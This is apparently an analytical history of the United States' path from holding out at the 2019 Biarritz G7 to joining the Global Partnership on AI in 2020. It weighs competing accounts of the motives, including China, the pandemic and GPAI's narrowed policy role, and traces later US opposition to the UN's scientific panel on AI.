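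The comparison with the climate panel survived too. GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the partnership as assessing "scientific, technical, and socio-economic information" on a "comprehensive, objective, open, and transparent basis", and mentions "options for adaptation and mitigation". These phrases come almost word for word from the IPCC's statement of its role. The document dates from November 2021, after Trump had left office, so it does not prove that his officials accepted the wording.

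The French government described the launch as the fulfilment of the original plan. According to the text on the Chamber of Commerce's site, it "crowns two years of work" by French and Canadian diplomats to carry out the joint statement of June 2018. The magazine Russian Mind gives a similar account and credits Cédric O with leading the negotiations. Each side had an interest in its own version, since Kratsios had to explain why his government was joining a project it had dismissed, and the French wanted to show that they had achieved their aim. Judging by the documents, the French are right about the mission and the structure, and Kratsios is right that GPAI had a smaller role in policy than the panel of 2018.

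### Why the decision came in May 2020

The narrower role best explains why the United States could join at all, because it addressed American officials' objections to too much regulation and too much overlap with the OECD. It explains the timing less well, because the two changes with known dates, at Biarritz and in Macron's October announcement, both came before Parker's objections appeared in print. Something else may have changed between January and May, such as the link to the OECD AI Principles or the list of working groups, but the documents do not date either more precisely than mid-2020.

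The United States held the G7 presidency in 2020, which put pressure on it to decide whether to join GPAI. Canada and France were close to launching the partnership, and the absence of the country setting the G7's agenda would have been conspicuous. The presidency also let the White House present the launch as partly its own work, and Kratsios told Fox News that "we've been driving an international effort" to bring allies together on AI. But the presidency lasted from January to December, so it helps explain why the United States joined in 2020 but not why it did so in May and June.

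The pandemic helps explain the timing. The ministers met on 28 May because of it, and it gave GPAI a first task that no government would oppose. In a declaration on Covid-19, joining an AI partnership looked like scientific cooperation, with little connection to the regulation that the administration disliked. According to ETCentric's summary, Kratsios also said that the pandemic had made fears about China more urgent, which would explain why an argument from 2019 carried more weight in 2020. But he is the only source for that claim, and he made it while defending the decision.

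How much China mattered to the administration in private is the hardest part to judge. The concern was certainly real, because the administration was in a trade war with Beijing, and in the week of the announcement China was demanding that it withdraw new export sanctions on Chinese technology companies. But China was also a convenient argument. Kratsios told Bloomberg that GPAI deserved an exception from the administration's usual scepticism of multilateral agreements because it was a check on China. An official who had to defend that exception to a sceptical president and party would probably have stressed China even if it was not the deciding reason.

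Kay Mathiesen, the Northeastern philosopher who had argued in January for joining, gave AP a commercial reason that Kratsios did not mention. Companies such as Microsoft, Google and Apple operate worldwide, so even if the United States stayed out, they might have to follow rules that the other G7 countries developed. No American official is on record giving this as a reason for joining.

Most likely, GPAI's smaller role in policy and its tie to the OECD made it acceptable to the United States, the American G7 presidency and the pandemic brought the decision forward, and the government pointed to China to justify joining in public. The drafts that governments exchanged between Biarritz and the end of May 2020 would show which changes the Americans asked for and when they got them, but none is known to be public.

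## How the episode is retold, and what the record supports

Later writers usually give the episode a sentence or two, as background to another story about AI. When they shorten it this much, they can misreport a proposal as a founding, or one of several reasons as the only one.

### What happened at Biarritz

The claim that the United States blocked the panel at Biarritz is stronger than what reporters wrote at the time. WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*, the January 2020 article with Parker's objections, called the country "the lone holdout" and said the project had not quite started. That May, The Next Web wrote that GPAI had made little impact since 2019 "partly because the US initially refused to join". Global Government Forum called the American position a "boycott".

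The United States can accurately be called a holdout, but "boycott" is too strong, because American officials discussed the project with the other digital ministers in May 2019 and Trump joined in issuing the Biarritz text that acknowledged GPAI. The Americans may well have prevented a launch at the summit, but no public record shows it. Even with American support, the project could not have had an impact in the months after the summit, because French and Canadian officials were still drafting the plan in November 2019 and no working body existed.

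Some accounts also place GPAI's founding at Biarritz. Byrd, in the G7 Research Group's compliance report, states that Trudeau and Macron "established" it on 26 August 2019, and cites a news release from Trudeau's office. In a Security Council debate in September 2025, France's delegate also said that France had launched GPAI alongside Canada in 2019, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

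Both are about ten months too early. The leaders at Biarritz only acknowledged a proposal, and GPAI began on 15 June 2020, according to the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). The earlier date makes the United States look like a late entrant to a Canadian and French body rather than one of GPAI's founders.

### China as the only reason

Biometric Update's *G7 AI partnership seeks standards to support shared values, counter China’s influence*, published the month after the American announcement, states most plainly the claim that China alone explains the decision. It argues that GPAI "only happened" after Western democracies, "notably the United States", realised that separate national efforts would not stop China from dominating AI. The Next Web likewise described the United States as joining to contain China's influence.

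American officials encouraged this reading. Kratsios talked mostly about China, and Parker, who had argued against the project in January, said shortly after the June launch that GPAI should be "a good counter to China". *Going Nuclear?*, an essay on AI governance that Backovsky and Bryson wrote after the G7's 2023 Hiroshima summit, quotes the remark from a Politico article. But Kratsios also credited a year of negotiations and a change in the group's scope, and the administration had held the same view of China while it was staying out. China was one reason for joining, and the one officials chose to stress, but the record doesn't support the claim that it was the only one.

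Germany nominated Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, as one of GPAI's first experts. According to Backovsky and Bryson, at least a few of the experts doubted that China was the unstated target and thought that governments wanted to learn how to negotiate with large technology companies. Talk of liberal democracy also faded quickly, as Singapore took a leading role and GPAI reached out to countries such as Türkiye and Egypt. This is good evidence of how GPAI worked but weaker evidence of why Washington joined, since Kratsios and Parker may have hoped for an alliance that the other members did not want.

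The essay also suggests that a body like the G20 would have suited a group worried mainly about China. That would be true if the aim had been to agree on rules with Beijing, but Kratsios wanted to organise democracies without China.

China was never a member of GPAI, so Global Government Forum is wrong that China would have been able to "wield too much influence in the group" if the United States had stayed out. The article also quotes Kratsios on Chinese companies and UN standards, so the writer may have applied that worry about the UN to GPAI. China is now less likely to join than it was then, because the OECD now requires the consensus of all existing members to admit a new one, so the United States alone can keep China out.

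### Ethical guidelines and standards

The Associated Press story of 28 May 2020, as Manufacturing Business Technology ran it, opens by calling GPAI "an international panel for setting ethical guidelines". A few paragraphs later, Kratsios says the panel will not set standards or make policy. Biometric Update went further than AP, writing that the "most obvious goal" would be AI standards that steer software developers towards political and industrial ends. Bloomberg was more careful, reporting that GPAI would study the technology, make recommendations, and advise companies and governments.

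Of the three descriptions, only Bloomberg's is right about the body that the United States joined. Backovsky and Bryson write that the Trump administration demanded the clause in GPAI's rules that excludes work on norms and policy. If they are right, the clause is older than the known version of the rules, which dates from after Trump left office. Their essay gives no source for the demand, and it dates the original Canadian and French proposal a year too early. But Bryson had many conversations with people involved in GPAI, often on condition that she not name them, and the demand matches what Kratsios told AP in 2020.

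The clause restricted GPAI more than its wording required. According to the same essay, the original understanding was that GPAI, unlike the EU, would have no power to agree on policies that member states must turn into law. For at least the first three years, however, the steering committee read the clause much more broadly, as barring GPAI's experts from studying the governance of AI at all. This astonished outsiders, for example at the UN, who had thought governance was GPAI's main purpose. The experts had to think up their own projects and write reports on them, and at the first two annual meetings they mostly sat in the audience. Washington was not solely responsible for the restriction, because the steering committee chose this reading and kept to it after Trump had left office.

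The AP's description has become less wrong since GPAI's merger with the OECD's work on AI, announced in New Delhi in July 2024. The merged partnership kept GPAI's name. According to the OECD, it brought together the OECD's members, the EU and six other countries. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026. GPAI still cannot bind anyone, but it now works on policy and voluntary guidelines. Its plenary endorses "policy outputs", and one of its projects is the reporting system for the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative with a voluntary code of conduct.

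### The end of the IPCC for AI

The 2024 Brookings history of GPAI comes closest to blaming Washington for the loss of the climate model. It attributes the change of name to the Trump administration's dislike of the IPCC. Backovsky and Bryson report another explanation from unnamed informants. According to them, the sponsors had presented AI to governments as if it were a natural phenomenon like the climate, with a new science needed to understand the behaviour of machines. The G7 governments soon decided that this was misleading, since AI depends far more on how people govern it than the weather does. Eline Chivot had made a similar objection in 2018. If the informants are right, the American refusal was only one reason the climate model was dropped.

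The idea survived in the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. An advisory body to the Secretary-General recommended the panel in September 2024, modeling it on the UN's existing bodies on climate change and atomic radiation. The General Assembly created it by consensus on 26 August 2025, together with a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports. The United States let the panel pass, although on the same day it demanded a vote on another text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and was the only country to oppose it.

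Six months later, on 12 February 2026, the United States tried to stop the General Assembly from appointing the panel's 40 members. Its representative asked for a recorded vote and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN’s mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay voted with the United States, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

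Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, also complained that the UN had chosen the panel's members in a "non-transparent way", according to an AP story in Newsday. Secretary-General António Guterres answered that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The panel includes two Americans and two Chinese experts.

The American representative also warned the UN not to "attempt to regulate or stifle" new technologies. The panel only assesses existing research and has no power to do either. Its members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and it presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise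 the evidence. Washington has opposed the UN panel more openly than it opposed IPAI, although IPAI planned to guide policy and so gave it more reason to complain about regulation.

American resistance helped keep the G7 from creating an IPCC for AI in 2019, but it did not end hopes for one. In January 2026 Trump ordered American agencies to withdraw from 66 international organisations. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), published in the Federal Register, lists the IPCC itself and the United Nations University, which had published Nicolas Miailhe's case for an IPCC for AI in 2018.

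### The episode as a precedent

Since 2025, writers have also used the story to show how far American policy has moved. In *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, Laura Caroli and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, list the OECD AI Principles, the G20's principles, and the American part in founding GPAI as steps from Trump's first term. They write that these steps, together with several from the Biden years, "embraced the role of international institutions in governing AI". The second Trump administration, they argue, has broken with that approach.

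They are right that policy changed, but GPAI is their weakest example. Their summary leaves out the year in which the United States refused to join. The administration then joined on the understanding that GPAI would make no policy, so it accepted international cooperation on AI, but hardly international governance of it. The OECD AI Principles fit the argument better because they make recommendations to governments.

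In the opposite reading, 2019 was the start of a consistent American refusal. This reading draws on news coverage from 2020. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, explained the initial American decision by saying that the administration "eschewed most international agreements". Biometric Update wrote that the White House had pulled out of almost every significant international agreement since 2016. That was an exaggeration, and it leaves out American support for the OECD principles and entry into GPAI.

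Kratsios's language is better evidence of continuity. He returned to the White House in Trump's second term as director of its science office, and on 24 September 2025 he told the Security Council that a good future with AI "is not found in bureaucratic management". Bureaucracy was also Parker's complaint about GPAI in January 2020. Kratsios named "climate catastrophism" among the ideological fixations that he said endanger progress, in the same sentence as "so-called existential risk". This makes Brookings' account of the name change somewhat more plausible, although a 2025 speech cannot prove a motive from 2019.

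The best-known sentence of that speech exists in two versions. According to Axios (2025) and NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, Kratsios rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The United Nations' transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), and its press summary both have "centralized control in global governance of AI". "And" would mean he rejected global governance as well as central control, while "in" would mean he rejected only central control and might still accept looser forms of cooperation. The transcript was produced by speech-recognition software that also misspells Kratsios's name, so it can't settle which word he used.

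Five months later, Kratsios (2026) removed the doubt by saying "We totally reject global governance of AI" in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He added that the administration had said so many times. He gave the speech in New Delhi on 20 February, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), eight days after the vote on the UN panel.

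### Whether the refusal covers GPAI

Read narrowly, Kratsios's rejection does not cover GPAI, which has no power to make rules. But in New Delhi he also advised other countries against joining international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". His objection could therefore extend to GPAI as a symbolic body, as well as to bodies that threaten self-determination because they can bind their members.

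The United States voted against the UN panel even though the panel cannot regulate anyone and does not even make recommendations, which suggests that a body's lack of power does not prevent US opposition. Lovelace's explanation of the vote suggests that membership was the deciding factor. She said the administration would support "like-minded nations working together" on AI in line with shared values, but would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Kratsios had similarly described GPAI in 2020 as a project of democracies with shared values.

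GPAI passes that test, though less clearly than it used to. Saudi Arabia joined in the same month as Lovelace's speech, and the United States could have blocked its entry under the consensus rule. Either Washington considers Saudi Arabia like-minded on AI, or it does not apply the test strictly to its partners.

Its conduct also suggests that the refusal does not extend to GPAI. Neither GPAI nor the OECD is on the January list of 66 organisations, although the review behind the list was meant to cover every intergovernmental organisation the United States belongs to. According to the memorandum, the review is continuing, so GPAI could still appear on a later list. On the day of Kratsios's speech, GPAI's ministerial council met on the margins of the same summit. The co-chairs' summary, GPAI (2026), does not name the countries that attended, and it is unclear whether an American took part.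 Kratsios did not mention GPAI in the speech, and his example of a forum with an "atmosphere of fear" was the UN's Global Dialogue.

Even there, the United States has taken some part. It sent a senior adviser from Kratsios's office to the dialogue's first session in July 2026, where the adviser spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty, Tanner and colleagues report. In June it had signed a joint statement on AI with 34 other countries at its own summit. The administration rejects "global governance" in general terms but decides case by case whether to take part, and it is most comfortable where it leads or can choose its partners.

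The US wish to counter China has changed less than the way China figures in US arguments about international bodies. In 2020 Kratsios gave Chinese influence as a reason to join one. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 still lists countering Chinese influence in such bodies as a goal, but CSIS observes that Kratsios aimed in his UN speech to shrink the bodies' role, whereas an earlier administration might have tried to lead them.

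In July 2026 the OECD still listed the United States among GPAI's 46 member countries, and there is no known announcement of a withdrawal since.
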